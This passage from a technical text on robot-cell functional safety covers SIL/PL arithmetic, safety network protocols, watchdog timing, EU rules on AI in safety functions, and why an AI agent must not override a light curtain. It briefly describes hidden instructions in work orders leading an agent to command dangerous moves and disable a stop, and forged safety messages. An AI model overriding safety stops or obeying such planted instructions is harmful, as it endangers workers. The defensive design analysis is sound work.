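4.0 × 10⁻⁸ + 10⁻⁴ = 1.0004 × 10⁻⁴ per hour

The function's failure rate now exceeds the upper limits of SIL 1 (10⁻⁵ per hour) and PL a (10⁻⁴ per hour), so it has no rating on either scale. The certified hardware contributes only 0.04% of the failures, so improving it cannot restore the rating. Even a gateway a thousand times better, at 10⁻⁷ per hour, would give a total of 1.4 × 10⁻⁷, which is SIL 2.

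The sum does not include the gateway on the command path. IEC treats the safety system as separate from and independent of the ordinary machine control, and leaves the reliability of the ordinary control out of the evaluation. The plant therefore also cannot count the gateway toward PL e. Even if the gateway checks for a permit before every command, the curtain, controller and contactors must reach PL e on their own.

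### Why testing cannot qualify the gateway

An engineer who doubts the assumed 10⁻⁴ might propose to run the gateway for a long time and count its dangerous failures. Let λ be the true failure rate, and assume that it stays constant. The probability of seeing no failure in t hours is then e^(−λt). To support a rate below 10⁻⁷ with 95% confidence, the run must be so long that a gateway with a rate of exactly 10⁻⁷ would have only a 5% chance of getting through it without a failure:

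e^(−λt) = 0.05

t = ln 20 / λ ≈ 3.0 / 10⁻⁷ = 3.0 × 10⁷ hours

That time, 3 × 10⁷ hours, is over 3,400 years. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces a table of such times from an IEC 61508 annex on software with a history of use. The table gives 3 × 10⁸ hours for SIL 3, ten times as long, because it uses the lower end of the SIL 3 band.

For functions needed no more than once a year, SIL 3 takes only 30,000 demands without a failure in the same table. A busy agent could send a gateway that many requests in a day, but this column does not apply to a function used that often. The stop at the loading opening belongs on the hourly scale.

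Running 1,000 copies of the gateway side by side would cut the time to about three and a half years. Daniels and Tudor object that a million copies running for one hour each show nothing about the second hour. One of their examples is a counter like the Therac-25's, which works correctly 65,535 times before it overflows. Another is a program that mishandles 29 February. If started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without a failure before failing on 29 February 2020.

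The calculation also depends on several other conditions:

- The run contains no failure. After a failure and a repair, the count starts again from zero.
- Nobody changes the software or the hardware it runs on.
- The requests and surroundings during the test match those in later use.
- Someone or something notices every failure.

A gateway that uses a language model to judge requests would struggle with all of these. Its operators will want to update the model long before the test is over. Even if they don't, a new version of the agent making the requests will send different ones. To recognize a failure, the testers also need a reliable way to decide which requests the gateway should have held.

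Better test methods do not remove the obstacle. Ladkin (2005) calls it a hard mathematical limit and notes that two pairs of researchers reached it independently in 1993 using different kinds of statistics. Faster computers help with the number of hours required, since engineers can simulate years of operation. But Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, point out that this raises doubts about whether the simulation and its judgements of correct and incorrect behaviour can be trusted.

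The manufacturer of a safety controller calculates the hardware's failure rate from data on the components and their diagnostics, rather than by running the controller for 3,400 years, and supports the software with evidence about its design. DO-178C, the civil aviation software standard, states explicitly that developing software to a given level does not give it a failure rate. Daniels and Tudor defend this approach by citing its record. They found no case in nearly thirty years of an airliner being destroyed in passenger service because software developed to DO-178C or its predecessor failed to carry out its requirements.

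This is good evidence of careful development, but it does not cover flawed requirements, which Leveson blamed for nearly all software-related accidents and which contributed to the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

Design evidence is thus an alternative to testing, and developers could in principle provide it for conventional gateway code. Providing it for a language model is much harder. For the third edition of IEC 61508, IEC lists traceability requirements for the whole software life cycle and new requirements for regression testing, which checks that a change has not broken what worked before. Nobody can trace a safety requirement to particular numbers in a large neural network the way a reviewer can trace it to a line of code.

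### The dispute over SIL figures for software

Specialists disagree about whether a failure rate for software means anything. ISO's definition of "failure" does not apply to items that consist only of software, because a program does not wear out; it either contains a fault or doesn't. Defenders of failure rates reply that nobody knows when the program will meet an input that exposes the fault, so the timing can be treated as random. The 10⁻⁴ assumed for the gateway makes sense only as a guess at how often such inputs occur.

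Daniels and Tudor reject most such figures because the usual models assume that a program has the same chance of success on every run. Stored data and changing surroundings make that assumption false. They prefer formal methods, which prove mathematically that a design has stated properties. In an automotive trial they report, engineers using a formal tool found all 48 planted errors and one that nobody had planted, in far less time than reviewers working by hand. The tool came from Tudor's company, and the trial measured how well engineers found errors in a design, not how safe the design was in use.

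Littlewood and Strigini want to keep probabilities but also criticize SIL. They argued in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) that the reliability demanded of critical software often exceeds what anyone can demonstrate. Looking back in 2011, they found it "astonishing" that users of IEC 61508 still did not agree on what following the practices for a given SIL proves about the finished system. In their view, good practice makes it more probable that a program has no faults, but it does not show that a program with faults will fail less than once in ten million hours, even though a SIL label on software encourages people to think it does.

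This criticism is persuasive, and it also gives less reason to trust the numbers for certified controllers, since they run software too. The hardware part of a SIL 3 claim is based on failure data and a calculation that others can check, while the software part depends on the judgement that a demanding process leaves few dangerous faults.

Different programs for the same task can still fail together. In a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, programs written independently to the same specification failed together on more tests than chance would explain. A later analysis by Les Hatton found that a majority vote among three of them was still five to nine times more reliable than a single version, but the gain would have been much larger if their failures had been independent. The gain should be smaller for two gateways that consult the same language model, because they share most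 of their possible causes of failure.

Daniels and Tudor exempt software interlocks that are pure logic, with no memory of earlier runs, from their objection. A gateway's rule "send the command only if the permit is present" can come close to this if engineers keep it in a small piece of code separate from the language model. They could then test it exhaustively or prove it correct. The proof would not cover the server, the network or the age of the permit, so the rule would still not count toward the sum for the stop.

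## Safety messages over ordinary networks and the timeouts that stop a machine

In a small robot cell, a pair of wires connects the light curtain to the safety controller. On a larger production line, the signal often travels over a network cable that also carries camera images, production data and perhaps an AI agent's requests. An ordinary network can lose or delay any message, but a stop that depends on one can still reach SIL 3 because the safety devices at its ends stop the machine when valid messages don't arrive in time.

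### From dedicated wires to shared cables

Until about 2000, many rules forbade sending safety messages over ordinary networks. According to Process Online's *Safety fieldbus in the process industries*, a 1996 US standard for process plants required dedicated wiring for every field device, and a 1999 standard required hardwired signals for emergency fuel shut-off. For machinery, a Schneider Electric manager quoted in Control Design's *Control Buses and Safety Networks Speed Up, but Remain Divided* said that US and European electrical codes required emergency shutdowns to be electromechanical.

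Separate wires were simple but inflexible, because rearranging a production cell meant rewiring its safety circuits. *Standard bus systems in safety technology* (2014), from IFA, the research institute of the German accident insurers, gives car factories as an example of plants that need to rearrange cells quickly.

According to *Profisafe celebrates ten years of safety on a common cable*, PROFIsafe, a safety protocol for the industrial networks PROFIBUS and PROFINET, began when a petrochemical company asked whether a shared network could carry safety functions. Twenty-five safety companies met in September 1998 to discuss requirements, and the first specification was ready for the Hanover Fair in 1999.

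Meanwhile, the German institute was studying under what conditions standard networks could carry safety signals. DGUV's *Transmission of safety-related signals via standard field bus systems* describes how its researchers started from a list of transmission errors compiled for railways and calculated how many errors per hour would escape detection. The results went into the international standard IEC 61784-3. Automation World's *The Latest on Emergency Stops* (2006) reports that the 2002 edition of the US machinery standard NFPA 79 allowed safety PLCs, safety networks and emergency stops connected through them.

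With the old wiring, a cut wire from a light curtain stops the machine. The designers had to replace this useful property because cutting a network cable leaves the last message in the receiver's memory, where it still reads "clear".

*SafetyBUS p* (Brinkmann, 2000) describes an early safety network from the German manufacturer Pilz. Its devices send data only when something changes, so silence could mean that nothing has happened or that the cable is broken. The network therefore tests every connection at regular intervals. If a reply doesn't arrive within the time limit, the affected group of devices switches its outputs to zero volts.

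### The black channel

The common rules in IEC 61784-3 (IEC, 2021) are based on the black-channel principle. Engineers assume that everything between the two safety devices, including cables, switches, radio links and communication software, may lose or alter any message. The safety devices add their own checks to each message, and the network carries it like any other data. Only the two devices need certification, so a plant can replace the network between them without recertifying them, as RT-RK's *Enabling Functional Safety Over Standard Industrial Networks* points out, although a slower network may require longer timeouts.

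| Error | Example in the robot cell | Main check |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | A network switch drops the message "curtain interrupted" | timeout |
| Delay | The message arrives half a second late | timeout |
| Repetition | A faulty switch keeps resending an old "clear" | monitoring number |
| Wrong order | An old "clear" arrives after a newer "interrupted" | monitoring number |
| Corruption | Interference turns a 0 into a 1 | checksum |
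| Wrong sender | The "clear" comes from the curtain of the neighbouring cell | identifiers |

The standard lists eight errors because it distinguishes three ways in which a message can come from the wrong place.

### One exchange in OPC UA Safety

OPC UA Safety is Part 15 of the specification for OPC UA, the industrial data protocol. The industry body OPC Foundation maintains it, and it became an international standard with IEC's *OPC Unified Architecture* (2025). It is mainly intended for links between controllers. Suppose, then, that the robot cell has two safety controllers. One at the loading station reads the light curtain, and one in the robot's cabinet operates the contactors. The specification calls the sender of the safety data the provider and the receiver the consumer. The consumer starts every exchange:

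1. The robot's controller starts a watchdog, a timer that forces the safe state when expected messages stop arriving. It then sends a request containing its own identifier and a monitoring number, say 5,001. Every request has a new number.
2. The loading station's controller reads the state of the curtain. It copies the monitoring number into its response, adds its identifiers and calculates a 32-bit checksum over the safety data and these additions.
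3. The robot's controller recalculates the checksum, compares the identifiers with those the engineers configured, and checks that the number is 5,001.
4. If everything matches, it passes "clear" to its safety program, restarts the watchdog and sends request 5,002.

The monitoring number limits the age of the information. The loading station's response must repeat a number that the robot's controller has just sent, so the station cannot have prepared the response earlier. The robot's controller can therefore measure the delay with its own timer, and the two controllers don't need synchronized clocks. After a restart, the numbering continues from a stored value or begins at a random one, because a controller that always began at the same number might accept an old response still held in the network.

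Besides the sender's name, the identifiers include the SIL the provider is capable of, so a consumer set up for SIL 3 rejects a response from a SIL 2 device. They also include a signature of the data format. In the specification's example, this prevents a consumer from reading a position in metres as one in inches.

The consumer discards any message that fails a check. After an isolated error, it repeats its request. If a second error follows too soon, or if the watchdog expires, it stops passing real data to the safety program and sends fail-safe values instead, which are all binary zeros. For the curtain, zero means "stop", as it does on the curtain's own output wires.

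### The failure rate of the link

For SIL 3, "too soon" means within an hour. This limit lets engineers calculate a failure rate without knowing anything about the network, because a link with more than about one detected error per hour shuts itself down. According to the OPC Foundation's numerical evaluation, the checksum misses at most 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ of corrupted messages. The rate of undetected errors is therefore at most

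1 per hour × 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ = 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour

The illustrative parts of the robot cell's stop had a combined failure rate of 4.0 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. The link raises this to 4.04 × 10⁻⁸, an increase of 1%. The stop function would lose its rating if an action gateway had to interpret the stop signal. The same server could carry black-channel messages between the two controllers without affecting the rating, because the robot's controller would detect the server's errors, but the robot would stop each time the server crashed.

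The calculation covers only accidental faults. The checksum formula is public, so anyone who knows the identifiers and can see the current request could construct a response that passes every check. OPC UA Safety sets no security requirements and calls for a separate threat analysis of each installation. The risk of forged responses deserves attention wherever an AI agent has broad access to the same network.

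### Operator acknowledgement

A machine should not necessarily restart as soon as a broken link recovers, which may happen within a second. After repeated corrupted messages or a wrong identifier, a person must acknowledge the fault before the consumer returns to using real data. After a timeout, acknowledgement is required by default, and OPC Foundation's *Service interfaces* allows engineers to switch off this requirement only if an automatic restart is safe.

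The consumer requests acknowledgement once communication is working again. It accepts only a signal that changes from 0 to 1 after that request, so a jammed button cannot restart the machine. The person who acknowledges the fault is also expected to check the installation. At SIL 2 or 3, more than one such stop a day points to interference, an overloaded network or a poor connection, and the OPC Foundation warns that skipping the check can be unsafe. If software acknowledged each fault automatically, the robot would run again without anyone looking for the cause.

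### PROFIsafe and Universal Robots

PROFIsafe uses much the same checks. According to PROFIBUS & PROFINET International's *PROFIsafe System Description* (2016), both ends generate the same sequence of monitoring numbers and include the current one in the checksum calculation, so an old message fails the checksum. The number itself is never sent over the network. The designers chose a 32-bit number because network switches can store messages and release them later, and an alternating bit would only distinguish each message from the one before.

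Each receiving device has a watchdog timer that restarts with every new valid message. If the timer runs out, the device switches to substitute values, which are zeros by default. The designers also allowed for equipment that is not safest when switched off, such as a burner's fan.

Universal Robots' *PROFIsafe* describes an interface used on the company's robot arms. A safety PLC sends the robot a message with separate fields for an emergency stop and a safeguard stop, which is used for protective devices such as light curtains. In both fields, 1 means normal operation and 0 means stop. A 0 in another field activates reduced safety limits. Because PROFIsafe substitutes zeros for missing data, losing the link should stop the robot.

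The two stops differ in what happens to the motors:

- **The emergency stop** is a category 1 stop under IEC 60204-1. The robot brakes under control, and the motors then lose power.
- **The safeguard stop** is a category 2 stop. The robot also brakes under control, but the motors stay powered. Automation World reports a consensus that this is unacceptable for emergencies.

To end a safeguard stop, the PLC must set the stop field back to 1 and then change a separate reset field from 0 to 1, so the arm does not restart just because the light curtain is clear.

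Universal Robots rates the interface at PL d with a Category 3 circuit (circuit categories are unrelated to stop categories). The safeguard stop has a failure rate below 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. PROFIsafe is suitable up to PL e, so the limit comes from the robot's stop function. If the risk assessment for a loading opening requires PL e, this stop is not enough by itself, even if the network never fails.

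### A broken link with a 100 ms watchdog

In an illustrative setup of the two controllers linked by OPC UA Safety, the watchdog is set to 100 ms and the robot's controller checks it every 10 ms. The contactors and brakes need another 150 ms to stop the arm.

| Time | Event | Curtain state used by the robot's controller |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | The last good response arrives. The controller restarts the watchdog and sends the next request. | clear |
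| 5 ms | A network switch fails, and no further response gets through. | clear |
| 30 ms | A worker reaches through the light curtain. | clear, although this is now wrong |
| 100 ms | The watchdog expires. | clear |
| by 110 ms | The controller notices the expiry and substitutes zeros. The contactors begin to open. | 0, stop |
| by 260 ms | The arm stands still. | 0, stop |

The robot's controller stops the arm because it can no longer confirm that the opening is clear. It receives no message that a worker has reached in, and it would also stop the arm if nobody were there.

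In this example, the controller can rely on a false "clear" for up to 80 ms. No network protocol can eliminate this period, but the watchdog limits it, and engineers can allow for it when they position the curtain.

### How the watchdog adds to the response time

The worst case is longer than the timeline suggests, because the last good response may already be out of date when it arrives. OPC Foundation's *Safety communication layer management* gives the upper limit for the link as

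response time = 2 × watchdog time + consumer cycle time

In the example this is 2 × 100 + 10 = 210 ms. The worst case unfolds as follows:

1. The loading station's controller reads the curtain just before the worker's arm interrupts it, and prepares the answer "clear".
2. The response takes almost 100 ms, so it arrives just before the watchdog expires. The robot's controller accepts it and restarts the watchdog.
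3. The next exchange fails, and another 100 ms pass.
4. The watchdog expires just after the controller has checked it, so the controller notices one cycle later, after a further 10 ms.

An earlier text from the OPC Foundation counted the watchdog time only once, which would give 110 ms. With the hardwired stopping time of 0.2 s, the required safety distance at the loading opening was 400 mm. Adding 210 ms for the link increases it to 656 mm. The earlier formula would give 500 mm, which would put the curtain about 16 cm too close.

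PROFIsafe instead adds up the worst normal delays of all the parts, then adds the extra time lost if one part fails and its watchdog has to expire. It counts only one such failure, on the assumption that two parts will not fail at the same moment.

The watchdog timeout can easily add more delay than the electronics. Beckhoff's *TwinSAFE reaction times* gives typical switch-off times of 2 to 3 ms for an output terminal and about 20 ms for a servo terminal.

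A shorter watchdog would let the curtain be closer, but the watchdog must still leave time for a normal exchange. The OPC Foundation sets the minimum at the sum of the worst-case delays for the request, the provider, the response and the consumer. If each controller takes up to 10 ms and the network takes up to 5 ms in each direction, the minimum is 30 ms. With that watchdog, the link would add 70 ms and the safety distance would be 500 mm.

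At that setting, however, any unusual delay on the network would stop the robot. PROFIBUS & PROFINET International warns that frequent unnecessary stops may tempt production staff to tamper with safety functions or remove them. Settings in practice can be much longer. *Entering safety parameters*, from the German drive manufacturer SEW-Eurodrive, gives typical PROFIsafe watchdog times of 150 ms or more.

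### A refreshed signal and a one-time answer

Suppose that at 0 ms in the timeline the action gateway had also asked about the loading opening and correctly received the answer "clear". That answer became false at 30 ms, when the worker reached in. The robot's controller had withdrawn its own "clear" by 110 ms, but the gateway's record would still contain the old answer an hour later.

The robot's controller receives a continuously refreshed signal, which lapses when the link or the sender fails. It is essential that this happens without a cancellation message, which would have to travel over the same broken link. A one-time answer, by contrast, remains in force until something cancels it. The gateway can attach an expiry time, but ordinary software then has to enforce it.

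Messages can arrive on time and still carry outdated data. Suppose an intermediate program reads the curtain's state and republishes it every 100 ms. If its connection to the safety controller fails, the program may keep publishing the last value it read. A simple watchdog in the gateway would never expire, because messages would still arrive on time. OPC UA Safety prevents this by requiring each response to contain the latest monitoring number, which the program could not have obtained in advance.

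### What a gateway receives when it reads the safety status

A gateway usually gets the safety status by reading a variable over OPC UA, calling a web service, or subscribing to messages over MQTT, a protocol in which devices publish data through a central server called a broker. All three methods can deliver a correct value within milliseconds, but in their ordinary form none of them performs the full set of checks in a certified device.

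A web service may answer from a stored copy that is out of date. An MQTT broker can keep the last message on a topic and deliver it to a new subscriber, so a gateway that restarts in the morning may receive yesterday's "clear". Encryption doesn't solve this, because it can show that a message came unaltered from the right server but not that the server's information is current.

The gateway can also miss an event. Under OPC UA Safety, the provider must hold a brief stop signal until the consumer has had a chance to fetch it, which in some implementations means waiting until the monitoring number has changed twice. This requirement does not cover a gateway that reads an ordinary variable once a second. If an arm enters and leaves between two readings, both may show "clear", unless the safety program holds the stop until someone resets it.

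OPC UA Safety includes a diagnostic call for ordinary software. It returns the request and response from the last exchange and a counter of exchanges. If the link between the two safety controllers fails, the call may still return the old "clear", but the counter stops advancing. A gateway that uses this call should therefore check the counter as well as the value. Even then, the gateway cannot rely on the result for safety, because manufacturers may implement the diagnostics in software without a safety rating.

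A safety signal keeps its rating over any type of network because certified devices create and check it. Phoenix Contact's *Black channel principle* describes safety signals that travel over Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and even a cloud service between sites. A value that a gateway reads has no rating, even over a one-metre cable, because the receiving device is an ordinary computer.

Installing the complete protocol on the gateway would catch many outdated readings, but it would not make the gateway a safety device. The OPC Foundation reserves the protocol for safety devices and requires any exception, such as for testing, to be discussed with an official certification body. PROFIsafe has an equivalent rule because, according to PROFIBUS & PROFINET International, the protocol protects against transmission errors but not against errors inside the device. The gateway could receive a valid "interrupted"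 message, check it correctly, and still send the agent's command because of a bug later in its code.

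## What the rules allow AI and other software to do to a safety function

If a gateway receives a valid "interrupted" message and sends the agent's command anyway, the arm stays still because the safety controller has already cut the power. That protection would be lost if the gateway or the agent could also tell the safety controller to ignore the light curtain. Production managers might understandably want such an override, because a dirty lens can stop a line for an hour and an AI with a camera may be able to detect that nobody is near the robot.

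European law will allow AI to perform a safety function once an outside body has assessed it. It also leaves manufacturers fairly free to let AI command a machine that has working protection. Neither case covers software outside the safety system that overrules it.

### AI inside and outside the safety function

ISO and IEC classify the possible roles of AI in a technical report, TR 5469, which India adopted word for word as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report sets no requirements. It notes that the mature functional safety standards do not cover AI and that some expressly forbid it. Its classification starts with how close the AI is to the safety function. Most of the examples below apply its levels to the robot cell.

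| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | works inside the safety system and can make its decisions | a camera model that decides when to stop the arm |
| A2 | works inside the safety system but makes no decisions for it | a model that looks for signs of a failing contactor |
| B1, B2 | helps engineers develop the safety system | a tool that drafts part of the safety program |
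| C | stays outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | software that changes how often the curtain has to stop the arm |
| D | stays outside, with enough separation and control to have no effect | an agent that can request moves and nothing else |

A second scale grades the technology. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology under the existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods to fill the gaps in those standards, and no known methods would reduce the risk enough for Class III. Deep learning models usually belong in Class II or III, even when the program libraries they run on qualify for Class I.

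Class III technology has no accepted route at levels A to C. Level D allows any class, and it is the only level at which the AI may keep learning while it runs.

A large language model is hard to place above Class III because nobody can specify in advance everything it should do. A plant that wants such a model to run its robot therefore needs to reach level D. But an agent that tends to start the arm just as the worker arrives with a new tray makes the curtain act more often, which is the report's example of level C. To argue for level D, the plant should show that the stop is good enough however often the agent triggers it, even with the extra wear on the contactors, and that the agent has no access to the safety program.

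Specialists disagree on how soon AI will move inside the safety function. In *AI and Functional safety*, Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig (2024) expect this only in rare cases in the process industry. It would require extra phases of work that existing standards do not cover, including preparing the training data and monitoring the input for changes after installation. They adapt a design from TR 5469 in which a supervisor compares the AI's output with a safe range. The supervisor can restrict the output or switch to a simple backup that does little more than bring the plant to its safe state.

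Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, considers how anyone could verify machine-learning subsystems for such uses an open question. Michael Kindermann, head of functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, expects the burden of proof to shift. In *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI* (2025), he writes that after an accident today, people would ask why he had taken the risk of using AI, but that one day they might ask why he had not used it.

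### The standards in late 2026

ISO and IEC are developing a technical specification, TS 22440, to follow the report. Part 1 will contain requirements, Part 2 guidance and Part 3 examples. According to *Artificial intelligence*, the entry for Part 1 from DIN, the German standards body, that part covers conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI, as in the robot cell. Part 3 was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*. Myklebust and colleagues expect certification bodies to ask manufacturers to follow such reports and specifications, although neither is a full standard.

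Robots have their own standard, ISO 10218, which ISO revised in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the finished application, including the cell around the robot. The new edition makes explicit the functional safety requirements that were partly implicit in the old one. It also adds cybersecurity and incorporates the earlier guidance on robots that share space with people.

Its requirements apply to functions such as the protective stop and the speed limit, regardless of what sends the commands. A builder who replaces a fixed production program with an AI agent therefore still needs at least the same stop at the loading opening. The builder should also redo the risk assessment, because the arm may now make moves that nobody planned.

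### The EU Machinery Regulation

The most binding text is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation. It replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027, though some older summaries give 14 January, the date before a correction. The machine tool association CECIMO and other industry groups asked in their *Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions in the Machinery Regulation* (2026) for the cybersecurity provisions to be delayed until December 2027. The European Union amended the regulation in July 2026 without changing when it applies.

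The regulation applies to manufacturers, including companies that build machines for their own use. It exempts machinery specially designed for research and for temporary use in laboratories. Some of the rigs that AI agents now operate may be exempt, but an off-the-shelf robot arm is not exempt just because a laboratory bought it.

Software can be a safety component under the regulation if its maker intends it to fulfil a safety function and sells it separately. A gateway vendor that promises its product will protect workers from the robot may therefore be selling a safety component, with the duties that follow. If the vendor advertises the product only as a way to keep agents' requests orderly, it is selling ordinary software.

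Annex I sorts the riskier products into two groups. Part B includes devices that detect people, such as light curtains, and logic units for safety functions, such as safety controllers. Manufacturers may assess these products in-house if they fully apply the relevant harmonised standards. An outside body must always assess the products in Part A, which include safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". If a manufacturer builds such a system into a machine instead of selling it separately, the outside assessment covers only that system. A machine-learning replacement for the robot cell's light curtain could therefore need an outside assessment that the curtain does not need.

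The regulation does not define "self-evolving". A model that learns on the factory floor clearly qualifies, but many models stop learning before they leave the developer. Cristal Standards (2025), a consultancy, interprets the term to cover these models too. This interpretation is cautious and not an official ruling, so a manufacturer whose model no longer learns should ask the assessment body before assuming the term does not cover it.

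Until the July amendment, a machine with AI in a safety role was subject to both the Machinery Regulation and the EU's AI Act. The European Commission must now add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation itself, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that this should spare manufacturers a second conformity assessment and that its effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

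The AI Act will still help to decide which systems face the new requirements, and its definition of a safety component is wider. As quoted by the European Commission, it covers a component that fulfils a safety function "or the failure or malfunctioning of which endangers the health and safety of persons". A scheduling agent has no safety function, but its malfunction could endanger people if it drove an unprotected arm. An independent safety controller should stop the arm if the agent malfunctions. Keeping the controller separate from the agent may therefore also keep the agent out of the high-risk category, although the Commission's final text could set a different boundary.

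### What an override would do to the robot cell

Suppose an engineer adds an input called "ignore curtain" to the safety program and lets the gateway set it. The agent monitors the loading opening through a camera. When it detects a tray but no hand crossing the beams, it sends the gateway a request to set the input, and the robot keeps working.

The stop's rating applies to a particular circuit and program. Letting the agent override the stop changes the safety function from "stop when something breaks the beams" to "stop when something breaks the beams, unless the agent disagrees", and nobody has assessed that new function.

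The Machinery Regulation makes the limits of a safety function part of the manufacturer's risk assessment. After that, "no modifications are allowed to the settings or rules" by the machine or its operators if the changes could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. An agent on a remote server is arguably neither the machine nor an operator. But the European Union also requires that connecting another device, including a remote one, must not lead to a hazardous situation. The machine must record evidence of any intervention in its software, and a log of the safety software versions uploaded to it must be available for five years. An override that sets an input rather than changing the program might not appear in that log.

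The new input also adds the gateway to the failure sum for the stop, where an assumed 10⁻⁴ dangerous failures per hour was enough to remove any rating. If the gateway needs the override only occasionally, the input could be limited to, for example, ten minutes a day, or 0.7% of the time. The gateway would then contribute about 7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, and the total would fall within the band for PL d. But if the gateway enforces this limit itself, a fault could let it extend its own time, and the sum is no better than before. The safety controller could enforce the limit instead. The engineer would then have started to design a certified operating mode, and would still have to define what makes the mode safe and have it assessed.

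The greater loss is the stop's independence from the agent. Without the override, the robot hits the worker only if the agent commands a dangerous move and the stop also fails. These failures have little in common, since a language model's mistake does not weld a contactor shut. With the override, one mistake is enough, because an agent that takes a gloved hand for part of the tray will request the move and also ask the controller to ignore the light curtain. The Therac-25 similarly combined command and check in one program.

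Deception can have the same effect as a fault. Instructions hidden in a work order or a sensor label might lead the agent to command a bad move. If the agent can also disable the stop, the same instructions can make it do that too. In 2017, attackers compromised a petrochemical plant's safety controllers, its last layer of protection. From January, the regulation will require control systems to withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties". It is hard to see how a manufacturer could claim that a stop meets this requirement if a chat message can switch it off.

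The regulation allows a machine to start, or to restart after a stop, only when someone deliberately operates a control provided for the purpose. Releasing an emergency stop must not itself restart the machine, though it may permit a restart. As an exception, a machine in automatic mode may restart without intervention if this creates no hazard.

An agent may therefore request the next move after an ordinary pause in production. It should not press the reset after someone has entered the cell, because pressing it confirms that the cell is empty. If the agent can override the curtain, it can bypass that reset.

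### Software may add a reason to stop but never remove one

The safe way to combine the gateway with the safety controller is the logical AND that PLCopen uses for the output to the motors:

motion = (gateway allows) AND (safety controller allows)

With an override, the formula becomes

motion = (gateway allows) AND (safety controller allows OR override)

If the gateway controls the override, it can set it whenever it wants motion. The override then has the same value as "gateway allows", and the formula shrinks to

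motion = gateway allows

The safety controller has dropped out altogether. It is still in the cabinet with its certificate, but its answer no longer affects the result.

| Gateway | Safety controller | Result with AND | Result with gateway-controlled override |
|---|---|---|---|
| allows | allows | motion | motion |
| refuses | allows | no motion | no motion |
| allows | refuses | no motion | motion |
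| refuses | refuses | no motion | no motion |

The two designs differ only in the third row, the one in which the gateway is wrong and a worker is in the opening.

Engineers can add any number of further conditions to the AND. Each one can only reduce the set of situations in which the robot moves, so they can add a check without first proving that it is reliable. For example, a camera model might detect a ladder leaning over the fence, or a language model might flag a request that makes no sense at this stage of the job. A false alarm blocks a move that the safety controller would have allowed, but if the model misses something, the controller still gives the same protection as before. This makes the gateway a good place to try out AI that nobody could certify.

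The gateway should issue its extra stops through the command path, by refusing to send a move or requesting a halt to one in progress. If the stops entered the safety program instead, the engineer would have to show that this connection cannot disturb the certified logic. Letting an agent trigger a protective stop may also be useful. European Union rules make a comparable allowance for people. When a machine has several control positions, using one must lock out the others, except for their stop controls.

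Adding conditions to the AND rule causes more stops. If ten checks each refuse one safe move in a thousand, independently of each other, together they will refuse about one in a hundred. A line that makes 5,000 moves a day would lose about 50 of them, and someone will be under pressure to reduce that number.

### The case for letting software overrule a stop

Unnecessary stops can lead to injuries by prompting people to disable safety devices. Press operators removed the sweeping guards that Mcmaster complained about in 1932, and a modern maintenance team can bridge a light curtain with a short piece of wire, after which it protects nobody. If an intelligent override made the stops tolerable enough that people left the curtain connected, it might prevent more injuries than it caused, though logic alone cannot settle whether it would.

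The regulation addresses this concern but does not allow the override. Manufacturers must consider misuse that "may result from readily predictable human behaviour", and it is predictable that people will defeat an irritating guard. Guards and protective devices must not be easy to bypass. They must also obstruct the view of the process as little as possible and, if possible, allow essential work such as changing a tool without being disabled. A curtain that trips fifty times a day for no reason should therefore be fixed with a different curtain, a different layout or a better way to tell trays from hands.

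If AI provides that better way, the manufacturer can put it inside the safety system and have it assessed under Part A. The assessment will be slow and expensive, and may be impossible for some models at present, but the output of a model that cannot pass it is poor evidence that the opening is free of hands.

In other processes, stopping is itself dangerous. A robot that holds a casting with an electromagnet drops it when the power goes off, and a reactor may overheat if its cooling pump stops. An override seems attractive here because the agent may be able to assess the process better than a simple circuit can. The regulation already forbids the machine from dropping anything it holds, and it requires an emergency stop to act as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks". The emergency stop may also trigger protective movements, such as opening a press that has trapped someone.

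The engineer's task is therefore to choose the right safe state. For the casting, this might mean that the arm brakes while the magnet stays on under a separate backup supply. For the reactor, the pump's safe state is running, so the AND rule applies the other way round:

pump stops = (gateway requests a stop) AND (safety controller allows it)

In general, software may ask the machine to enter its safe state at any time, but it needs the safety controller's agreement to leave that state. An agent that could freely switch off a reactor's cooling pump could endanger the reactor, just as an agent that could disable a light curtain could endanger the worker it protects.

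A few plants have no single safe state. Whether to stop may depend on the stage of a reaction, so a fixed rule can be wrong. This is the best argument for giving software more authority. But errors do the most harm in these plants, so designers would least like to depend on an agent whose behaviour they cannot specify. Designers can often let the safety controller track the stage from its own sensors and choose between two or three prepared responses, while the agent advises the operators on anything those responses do not cover.

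### Certified ways to keep working

Maintenance offers the clearest example of a legitimate exception. A technician who teaches the robot a new position has to stand near the arm and watch it move, so the normal guard cannot stay in force. The regulation permits this through a selector that can be locked in each position, or another method that restricts the mode to certain operators. When the selector allows work with a guard open or a protective device disabled, it must at the same time:

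- disable all other control modes
- allow hazardous movement only while someone keeps operating a control
- allow such movement only under reduced risk, without hazards from linked sequences
- prevent anything that acts on the machine's sensors from setting off a hazardous movement.

If the designer cannot meet all four conditions, the selector must activate other measures that make the work area safe.

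The first condition shuts out the agent, because turning on the technician's mode turns off the agent's production mode. To meet the second condition, robots usually have an enabling device, a three-position switch on the handheld control unit. The robot can move only while the technician holds the switch in the middle position. It stops if the technician lets go or squeezes hard, because a frightened person may do either.

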